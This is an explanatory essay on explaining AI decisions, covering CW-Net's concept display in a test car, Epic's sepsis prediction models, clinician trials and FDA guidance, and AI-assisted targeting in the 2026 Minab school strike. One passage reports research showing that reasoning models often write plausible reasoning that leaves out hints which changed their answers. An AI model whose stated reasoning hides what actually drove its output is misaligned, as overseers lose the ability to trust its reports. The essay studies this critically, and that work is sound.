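Researchers call this leakage. In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated it with images of handwritten digits. They gave a model only two estimates for each image, the probability that it showed a 4 and the probability that it showed a 5. None of the images showed either digit, yet the model did better than chance at telling odd digits from even ones. In a car, "Approaching stopped vehicle, 88%" might partly reflect how smoothly the car would brake on a given path. The number would still have determined the choice, but its label would describe only some of what it measured.

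### Parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist

The researchers tested CW-Net in a real car on a closed course or private lot. An experienced safety driver engaged self-driving mode at the start of each test and took over if the car became unsafe. A support engineer and a researcher also rode in the car. The preprint reports three situations in which the explanations changed the driver's mind.

| Situation | Driver's first belief | Concept shown | Check | Result |
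|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked cars | The car stopped because of a pick-up and drop-off zone | "Close to another vehicle" was high | The driver moved the car away from the parked cars | The concept's probability fell and the car set off |
| Traffic cone | The car stopped because of the cone | "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before the stop, with no vehicle ahead | The researchers removed the cone | The car stopped at the same place |
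| Cyclist | The car was reacting properly to the cyclist | "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1% | The researchers analysed the planner afterwards | The planner had ignored the cyclist, and a backup system had stopped the car |

The parked-car test used a variant of CW-Net in which the concept classifier ran beside the planner, so the planner did not use the classifier's scores to choose a path. The argument for causal faithfulness therefore doesn't apply to this test, and Kenny and colleagues concede that the variant may be less faithful. Like the probes in MedCLIP, the classifier could show that the planner contained information about nearby vehicles, but not that the planner used it.

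Across the tests, the concept's probability was correlated with the car's speed, and Kenny and colleagues used this to predict when the car would stop and start. However, cars usually drive slowly near parked vehicles, so a correlation would be likely even if the concept had no effect on speed. Moving the car gave better evidence, but it also changed the car's position relative to everything else on the site, possibly including the pick-up zone. Moving the parked cars instead would have been a cleaner test.

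The cone test used the main version of CW-Net. The researchers aligned the runs with and without the cone in time and measured the distance between their curves. The distance was 1.12 for the probability of the concept and 1.6 for speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events. This rules out the cone as a necessary cause of the stop, but the test does not show what at that location made the planner respond as if a vehicle had stopped ahead. With a concept-bottleneck model, an engineer can also test the concept's role more directly by lowering the concept's score by hand and checking whether the planner still plans a stop.

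The cyclist test is the most important for safety. The car stopped every time, so an observer without the screen would have had good reason to trust it. The screen gave the driver reason to doubt it, and over several runs the driver began to engage self-driving mode at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the perception model had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. The car's rule-based safety system had overruled the planner. Volvo's City Safety system might have done the same in Tempe if Uber had left it on.

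This result does not fit Tomov's claim that a concept triggers the car's braking. The concepts determine what the planner chooses, but in the cyclist test the planner did not choose to stop. A simple message saying that the backup system had braked would have warned the driver sooner, without requiring any explanation of a neural network.

The low reading could also have had several causes. Kenny and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the preprint that the training data may have included too few cyclists, or that the training method was ineffective. The classifier might also have missed the cyclist while the planner reacted through another concept. The display gave the driver good reason to be careful, but the researchers had to examine the planner's inputs to find the cause. People had left out an input when they set up the planner, and that mistake could have been found without knowing what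 any weight in the network meant.

### How well observers predicted the car

For the published paper, the researchers also tested people who were not in the car. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that one online study involved nine experts from Motional and 30 nonexperts. A separate study of situational awareness compared CW-Net's explanations with information about speed and steering, using data from the 99 participants who remained after attention checks. According to The Rundown, the researchers reported that people predicted the car's behaviour better with the explanations, including during surprising events in the second study.

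These studies replaced an online study in the preprint, in which 120 people followed the events of the three track tests. One group saw CW-Net's explanation and the other saw a generic explanation that took similar effort to read, which was a sensible comparison. But participants only rated how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken first belief. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 with the generic one, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations. The lower agreement is unsurprising, because CW-Net's explanation gave a different reason for the stop than the driver's. Predicting what the car will do next is a harder and more useful test, because the explanation doesn't contain the answer.

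The newer studies also have limits. Nine experts are too few to show much about how experts in general would respond. The 99-person study used recordings made on public roads around Las Vegas while a person drove the car, so it provides little evidence about how people would respond in traffic to a car that CW-Net was driving.

### Errors in the display and the cost of reading it

The preprint's concept classifier made many mistakes. On scenes not used in training, it caught an average of 77% of real cases (recall), and an average of 23% of its detections were correct (precision). If a concept with these average scores were present in 100 scenes, the classifier would detect it correctly in 77 of them and wrongly in about 258 others.

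MIT News says the large training dataset lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. This is hard to reconcile with the preprint's precision of 23%, though the classifier may have improved since then. The Rundown notes that the published paper's supplementary results also show classification errors.

The explanations remain faithful despite these errors. If the classifier wrongly detects a stopped vehicle and the planner brakes as a result, the display correctly gives the reason for braking. A driver could still easily misread "Approaching stopped vehicle, 88%" as a statement about the road, when it describes what the planner is acting on. The driver has to look through the windscreen to find out whether a vehicle is there.

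A display with few concepts can also omit the reason for a decision. If CW-Net has no concept for a child about to run after a ball, the planner can respond to the child only through the concepts it has, and the driver will see one of those instead. Adding concepts would reduce this problem but give the driver more to read. According to The Rundown, the researchers' project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. The page also says that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages and that a commercial version would have to avoid distracting them.

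A car moving at 20 metres a second travels 20 metres while its driver looks at the screen for one second. In Tempe, reading a display like CW-Net's would have taken up part of the few seconds an attentive driver had to respond, and the display could not have helped Vasquez while she was watching her phone. In the cyclist test, by contrast, the safety driver used the display over repeated runs and became more cautious. CW-Net is therefore more promising as a tool for finding faults during testing than as an emergency warning.

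Better prediction may not lead to safer driving, and nobody has shown that CW-Net reduces crashes. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* describes a study in which people using automation rated their awareness of the situation higher than people who were driving themselves. But they were significantly worse at recognising hazards, and the car travelled further before they reacted, both to expected hazards and to surprises such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. An explanation could lose its benefit if it makes a driver trust the car more and watch the road less.

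A display of reasons could also affect who takes the blame after a crash. If "Close to cyclist" had stayed below 1% before a collision, a company could argue that the driver had seen a warning and failed to act. This would make the driver more of a moral crumple zone, in Elish's sense. But if the company stored the same readings in the event log, they would be evidence against it. An investigator could ask why the company kept testing on roads with cyclists when its own records showed that the planner hardly ever recognised one.

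### Networks that drive from camera images to a path

The researchers could find the fault in the cyclist test partly because Motional's perception model and planner were separate. They could see that the cyclist was in the list of detected objects but had no effect on the planner. An end-to-end driving network, which calculates a path or steering command directly from sensor data, does not have to produce such a list. In 2016, Nvidia engineers used about 72 hours of recorded human driving to train a network of this kind, which took in camera images and output only a steering command.

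A single network trained end to end can learn to keep useful information that a chain of separate models would discard, as Uber's software discarded Herzberg's tracking history. It might respond to a person leaning forward at the kerb, even if no engineer had thought to list posture as something to detect.

Some newer designs train all the parts together but keep outputs that people can read. UniAD, which Yihan Hu and colleagues published in 2023, detects objects, tracks them, predicts their movements and plans a path within one network. An investigator can check whether it detected a cyclist and where it expected the cyclist to go. But the planner also receives unlabeled internal features, so a correct box around the cyclist does not prove that the planner used that detection. In CW-Net's main version, by contrast, the reward depends only on the concept scores.

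Kenny and colleagues say engineers can add CW-Net to any trained network without retraining it from scratch, but they have not shown this for an end-to-end system. The network would need an internal stage like z, where it compares candidate paths, and some networks produce a single path without comparing alternatives. The concept layer would also have to preserve everything important in the camera images. A short list of concepts might discard the details that make end-to-end networks useful, or the concept scores might encode those details under misleading names.

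### Driving models that give reasons in words

Another approach is to have the model write out its reasoning. A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and produces both words and a path. It might write "A cyclist is moving into the lane, so slow down" and then output a path that slows the car. Words can describe far more situations than a fixed list of concepts, and passengers do not have to interpret percentages.

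Tomov warns that explanations in natural language may be inaccurate even when people understand them easily. If the model writes its explanation after choosing the path, the explanation is post hoc. If it writes the explanation first, the words can influence the path, but the model still has the images and, unlike CW-Net's reward layer, does not have to base its decision on the stated reasons.

Xurui Song and colleagues tested this in *More than Meets the Eye?* (2025) by training driving models that wrote reasoning before planning a path. Removing the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's own motion and its route lowered them sharply. They suggest that the reasoning was largely a by-product of training and not what determined the path. This result applies to the models they trained, and an average score could hide rare situations in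 which the reasoning affected the path.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) shows that general language models can also write plausible reasoning that leaves out something that determined their answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and answering exam questions is very different from driving.

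Developers can train a driving model so that its words match its actions. Nvidia reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, improved the consistency between reasoning and action by 37% in its driving model Alpamayo-R1. In a test car, the model responded in 99 milliseconds, the time a car travelling at 10 metres a second takes to cover about one metre. Consistency is useful because a passenger who reads "slow down" can expect the car to slow down. But it is weaker than faithfulness, which requires the stated reason to be the actual one. A model that brakes because of a shadow but writes that it is braking for a pedestrian is consistent but not faithful.

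An engineer could test for faithfulness by editing the words and leaving the images unchanged. Suppose the model writes "The road is clear, so continue" and plans to drive on. The engineer replaces this with "A cyclist is moving into the lane, so slow down" and lets the model plan again. If the planned path hardly changes over many such edits, the words have little influence on the driving. If the new plan slows the car, the words affect the driving, but the engineer still has to find out what made the model write them.

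## Sepsis alarms and clinicians' use of predictions they cannot check

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body damages its own organs in response to an infection. Many hospitals use prediction models to estimate which patients are developing it and to alert staff. A doctor or nurse who receives an alert has more time than a driver, often minutes and sometimes hours, and can examine the patient. But *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

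### What hospitals could know about the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes the model calculates a risk score from the data in a patient's record. If the score reaches a cut-off the hospital has chosen, the software alerts staff.

The first version was a penalised logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network. Like the output unit of the small pedestrian network, it converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a score. Anyone with the inputs and weights could have worked out why a patient scored high. But the model was Epic's property, so the main obstacle to explaining its scores was secrecy rather than complexity.

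Epic's information sheet reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, where random guessing gives 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Across 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, they measured an AUC of 0.63.

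Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who led the research, explains that Epic identified cases by billing codes, though hospitals bill for sepsis in different ways. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model was therefore trained to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

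The researchers could discover all of this without examining the model's inner workings, using the stored scores, the patients' records and a definition of sepsis that did not depend on the model's training labels.

### Alarms per true case

Wong, Otles and colleagues report that at Michigan's cut-off, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which the patient had sepsis. The other entries in this table were calculated by subtraction.

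| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). Sepsis occurred in 12.1% of flagged stays (the model's positive predictive value), compared with 6.6% of all stays. Staff therefore had to assess about 8.3 flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Sepsis also occurred in 5.4% of stays without an alert, so the absence of an alert gave little reassurance.

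An alert is most useful when staff have not yet noticed the problem. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 flagged stays. If each assessment took ten minutes, staff would spend about 80 minutes for each true case of sepsis, and more than six hours for each case in which the alert could have led to earlier treatment.

Each stay counts once in these ratios, no matter how many times the score passed the cut-off. A patient who stays five days gets 480 scores, so the number of alerts on a screen could be much higher.

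### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. A person can read one tree, but following the sum of many is much harder. Hospitals can adjust the model using data from their own past patients before they switch it on.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the cut-off at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

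| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Cut-off | Flagged visits per true case | Median warning before onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 7.7 | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 3.8 | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 4.0 | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 5.0 | 4.2 hours |

The new version did better than the old one at every site and cut-off. On the same visits, the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and it flagged 7 to 14 visits per true case. Before clinicians had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was 0.80 to 0.90.

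Even so, most alarms are false. MetroHealth has the highest AUC in the table but more false alarms per true case than Oregon, because sepsis is rarer there. Of 1,000 MetroHealth visits, about 18 involve sepsis. The model correctly flags 11 of these and wrongly flags 39 (4%) of the other 982.

Repeated scoring adds to the workload. Staff who responded to every high score would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one reduces the number of alerts but does not make any of them more likely to be right.

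The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who already met the definition of sepsis by then. The excluded patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

Staff also influence the outcome that researchers use to judge the model. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if they had organ damage and clinicians had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, so a false alarm may later look like a correct prediction. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests this effect was small. The study did not test whether the model saves lives.

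### Checking, following or dismissing an alarm

A nurse who sees an alert can check it against the patient without understanding the model. She can measure blood pressure and temperature, look for a source of infection, and ask a doctor to order a lactate test, which helps show whether organs are getting enough oxygen. However, early sepsis is hard to recognise, so these checks may leave her almost as uncertain as before. Much of what she finds may also be in the record the model has already used.

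She can also follow the alert without a thorough check, or a doctor can order antibiotics based on it. Giving antibiotics to everyone the model flagged in the 2021 data would have treated 843 patients with sepsis and 6,128 without it. Antibiotics can have serious side effects, and unnecessary use makes bacteria more resistant.

Each alert is worth checking, even though dismissing it takes the least time and, with the first version, would have been right about seven times in eight. By the rule for braking in the Tempe case, checking a patient with a 12% chance of sepsis makes sense if the benefit of finding a case is more than about seven times the burden of a needless check. Sepsis is so dangerous that the benefit is surely that large.

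That calculation treats each alarm separately, but people who receive many false alarms tend to respond more slowly to later ones or stop responding, even when an alarm is true. This tendency is called alarm fatigue. If Michigan's staff had checked only half of the flagged patients, chosen at random, the model's effective sensitivity would have fallen from 33% to about 17%.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it. Someone may act on a wrong alert, or may overlook a visibly worsening patient because there was no alert. A ward can have both alarm fatigue and automation bias. Staff may ignore most alerts and still take the absence of one as a good sign, and with the first version both would have been mistakes.

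An explanation could in principle help with both problems. Suppose the screen shows that a patient's score is high mainly because of poor kidney function. A nurse who knows that the patient has had kidney disease for years can discount the alert in seconds. If the main reason is a drop in blood pressure during the last hour, she should go to the bedside at once. Experiments can test whether clinicians use explanations this way.

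### A trial with a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known of these experiments in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they gave nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure to hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For six cases, the clinicians also saw a model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see these predictions with explanations, shown as heat maps on the chest X-ray, and 231 to see the predictions alone.

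Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Without any model, participants were right 73.0% of the time.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 percentage points |

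The difference of about two points between the last two rows could easily be due to chance, and Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that explanations did not reduce the harm. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations explicitly showed that the model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit, a clinician had to notice the highlighted area, realise that it had nothing to do with the diagnosis, and then disregard the prediction.

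The figures also suggest roughly how much bias a hospital could tolerate. Suppose a model behaves like the standard one for most patients and like the biased one for the rest. Its benefit disappears once the biased share reaches about 20% without explanations, or about 33% with them, though the gap between these limits depends on differences that may be due to chance. The participants were also reading cases in a survey, without a patient to examine or a colleague to ask.

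### Newer trials of explanations

In most later trials, a good prediction helped clinicians, but results were mixed on whether adding an explanation helped further. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

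In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 clinicians diagnosed lung disease with the help of a conversational system. The format of the system's explanations affected the clinicians' speed, reported mental effort and trust in the system. Decision trees took the least effort and flowcharts the most, while highlighted text won the most trust. The researchers detected no effect on accuracy, but with 22 participants they could have missed a modest one. If format does not affect accuracy, a hospital should choose the one that people can read fastest, and should not treat trust as a sign of better decisions.

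*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the study included only cases in which the system's advice was correct. When advice is always correct, anything that makes people more willing to follow it will raise their accuracy, whether or not it improves their judgement. A trial has to include some wrong advice to distinguish better judgement from greater willingness to follow advice.

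Trials that do include wrong advice show large differences. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the system suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it did not. The accuracy of a clinician and a model together can be written as

A = m × a + (1 − m) × b

where m is the share of cases in which the model is right, a is the clinician's accuracy in those cases, and b is the clinician's accuracy in the others. With the autism figures, a model that is right 90% of the time gives a joint accuracy of about 60%, and one that is right half the time gives 51%. An explanation that raises a and lowers b by the same amount helps only if the model is right more than half the time. What clinicians need from an explanation is a higher b, and that is what the heat maps in Jabbour's study failed to deliver.

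Experience does not reliably protect people from following wrong advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, participants looked for middle-ear infections using advice that was right 86% of the time. Medical students showed the most automation bias, followed by the least experienced doctors. They were also more likely than others to reject correct advice, so they did not simply trust the advice too much. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, by contrast, clinicians with more years of experience followed the model's predictions more. On average, clinicians followed the predictions 86% of the time, sometimes when they were wrong. However, the study had only ten participants, and the cases the model got wrong were also the hardest ones.

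People may also fail to correct their trust as results come in. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found in experiments that physicians, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The participants chose only whether to give a treatment, and nobody told them whether the system had been validated. The researchers think the participants probably assumed it had been, as staff often do when a hospital introduces new software. On a real ward the evidence is harder to interpret, because when a patient gets antibiotics after a false alarm and recovers, the case looks like a success.

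### Less time, more reason to rely on the machine

Participants in most of these trials had as much time as they needed, unlike clinicians on a busy ward. *The PERFORM Study* (2025) measured the effect of time pressure on doctors training in obstetrics and gynaecology who worked without AI. Their accuracy on written cases fell from 73.2% to 49.6% when time was limited. Language models' accuracy on the same task fell from 76.9% to 67.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

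The study did not test doctors and models together, but its figures suggest that residents with plenty of time could have served as a real check on the models, because they were nearly as accurate. Under time pressure, the accuracy gap grew from about 4 percentage points to about 18. A resident would then have had more reason to follow the model and been less able to notice when it was wrong. An explanation that takes a minute to read would add to the time pressure.

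An early warning can relieve some of the time pressure. The second version of Epic's model gave staff a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours between a correct alert and the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis, which is enough time to read an explanation and repeat a blood test. But a nurse with several patients and dozens of alerts can't spend hours on each one, so she is limited by her attention rather than by the warning time. By contrast, the safety driver who learned from CW-Net's screen over repeated test runs had only one car to watch.

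### London's argument for validation over explanation

The philosopher Alex John London questions whether clinicians need explanations of a model's predictions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and that they still do not know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Theories about how the body works are often incomplete or wrong, and doctors who trusted them have given patients harmful treatments. In his view, doctors should justify a treatment with careful evidence that it works. He concludes that hospitals should judge a model the same way, by how accurate it proves to be for a specific purpose, and that insisting on an interpretable model could deprive patients of a more accurate one.

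Epic's two versions seem to support him. The company replaced a formula that a person could have read with a collection of decision trees that is much harder to follow, and the predictions improved. But Epic also changed the definition of sepsis and let hospitals adjust the model, so the trees may not account for all of the improvement. The trials also support him, because explanations at the bedside did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

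London's argument is harder to defend when a model fails at a new hospital. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside evaluations of the first Epic model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. London could fairly reply that this is why hospitals should validate models before using them, but validation is harder than the comparison with drugs suggests. Aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, although patients differ, whereas the inputs to a sepsis model depend on how quickly a laboratory returns blood counts, when doctors order antibiotics and what nurses write down. The second version's cut-offs varied between health systems, so a score of 20 would have triggered an alert in Michigan but at none of the other three.

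One trial can therefore support the use of a drug in thousands of hospitals, but a sepsis model needs a new test at each hospital and another when that hospital's routines change. Drug regulators also expect evidence that patients benefit. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so even the improved Epic model has not yet met London's own standard of comparison.

Knowing something about how a model works also improves validation. The first version of the sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who knew this would have suspected that some alerts only reflected a colleague's decision to treat, and would have tested the model on scores from before that decision. Similarly, researchers who suspected that a chest X-ray model was using a shortcut knew to swap the side markers on the images. London's argument is convincing as a reason not to rely on explanations at the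 bedside, but it gives hospitals less reason to buy a model without asking what inputs it uses.

### The FDA's independent-review criterion

Under US law, whether software is a medical device, and so whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees it as one, depends partly on whether clinicians can check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions with recommendations. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

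The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this fourth criterion. Developers should state the software's purpose and inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and say which patients the data came from. The output should also include information about the individual patient, including whether any expected data are missing. The FDA asks for this regardless of how complex the software is or whether it is proprietary. The agency does not require an interpretable model, but software can fail the criterion just because its inputs are hidden. In one FDA example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails because the clinician can't see which inputs it used or which of them most influenced the result.

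Time-critical software fails the criterion whatever its developers disclose, because a clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its output. The FDA adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. Its examples of devices include software that detects sepsis or stroke and alerts a professional. The forecast period alone can determine whether the agency intends to enforce device requirements. It does not intend to enforce them for one kind of program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events, but it does if the same program predicts those events for the next 24 hours.

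The current text of the FDA's guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the 2022 guidance treated urgency under the third criterion and that the 6 January version moved it to the fourth. The National Law Review reported that a reference to urgency remained under the third, possibly by oversight. The FDA's revision history records a correction of this kind on 29 January, though several examples still cite both criteria. The guidance is not legally binding, and Covington considers the agency's overall approach unchanged.

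Lawyers have criticised the rule. Covington points out that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". A sepsis alert that comes ten hours before onset might leave enough time for review, yet the example makes no exception for it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA cites only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute to support its concern about automation bias.

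The newer medical trials support that concern better than the FDA's citation does. But they also cast doubt on the assumption that clinicians with enough time will use the information they get to resist a bad recommendation. Jabbour's participants were not responding to an emergency, and they could see what the biased model had used. The FDA does ask for more than a heat map, and a warning that a model had performed badly in patients over 80 might have helped, even though highlighting a bone did not. A trial of such a warning would be worthwhile.

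When software is regulated as a medical device, its developer is accountable to a regulator that can demand evidence. If the software is exempt, the hospital and the clinician have to judge it themselves. However, Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them, and that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model.

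## Military targeting software and the strike on a school in Minab, 2026

A nurse who doubts a sepsis alarm can examine the patient, but officers who approve missile targets usually work far away and know a site only from images, reports and database entries. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US Central Command (Centcom), which conducted the attack, had prepared its targets with the Maven Smart System, a program that combines several kinds of AI.

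Most public information about the Pentagon's inquiry comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times also published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg's main sources were anonymous officials who took part in the inquiry.

### What Maven does and where people decide

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes its two main parts. Perception models, trained on large amounts of drone video and other imagery, detect objects such as vehicles. The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, combines feeds from drones, satellites, radar and text in one display. The Los Angeles Times reports that it has more than 150 data inputs. A Pentagon official said in September that the system had more than 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper,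 2026).

Maven looks like a map to its users. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, compares it to Google Earth in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. White dots mark places, and each dot has details such as the place's coordinates, what is there, and whether it is friendly or hostile. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that the software can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and compare the fuel and munitions a strike would need. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise documents for it.

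Reports differ on how much the language model contributes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Both accounts could describe the same function. No public document explains how Maven ranks targets.

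People make the formal targeting decisions, but Maven can influence which sites they consider, in what order, and what they see about each one. A proposed target passes through what the military calls the kill chain, a series of steps that traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven is used between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, said on 11 March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

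Several reviews are a strong safeguard only if the reviewers use different evidence. If five reviewers each independently caught half of all wrongly listed targets, only 1 error in 32 would get past all five. But if they all relied on the same database entry, an error in that entry would get past all five.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR that satellite images show a wall separating the school from the base went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. A Reuters report, republished by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school also had a website and had been visible online for years.

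An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the main target database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The Iranian navy was also a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which The New York Times says had focused more on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

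NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a June report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because an image from 2019 should have shown the pitch and painted walls visible in 2018. The image may have been older than reported, or the officials may have failed to recognise the school in it.

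In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that this order left less time to finalise targets. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. The Minab site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, was among the targets recommended for the first day. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's findings, reports that confidence in this classification remained high at every stage of review.

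Two further checks might have caught the mistake. Commanders can request target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Centcom did. Specialists in preventing civilian harm could also have reviewed the site. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme, launched in 2022, that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Centcom's own team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from it looked at the Minab site. The officials could not say whether such a review would have raised doubts.

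The first missile struck at about 11:16 or 11:20 a.m. local time, according to witnesses and Iranian media cited by Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties. A teacher said the second followed less than a minute later. The school had just announced that it was closing because of the war, and many parents had not yet arrived to collect their children.

Reported death tolls range from just over 150 to at least 175. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave the highest figure on 11 March, while *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gave at least 168. In April the local prosecutor lowered Iran's official count from 168 to 156, including a six-month-old fetus. Airwars's entry identifies at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, though another passage in it gives a minimum of 152. The later counts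 are more reliable because they rest on identifying individual victims.

### What the inquiries have made public

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike. By 11 March a preliminary inquiry had reached the same conclusion, and a US official told the Washington Post that the probable cause was an intelligence error about the location (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). People briefed on the inquiry said it had not yet established why the military used outdated information or who had failed to verify it (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, Oman Observer).

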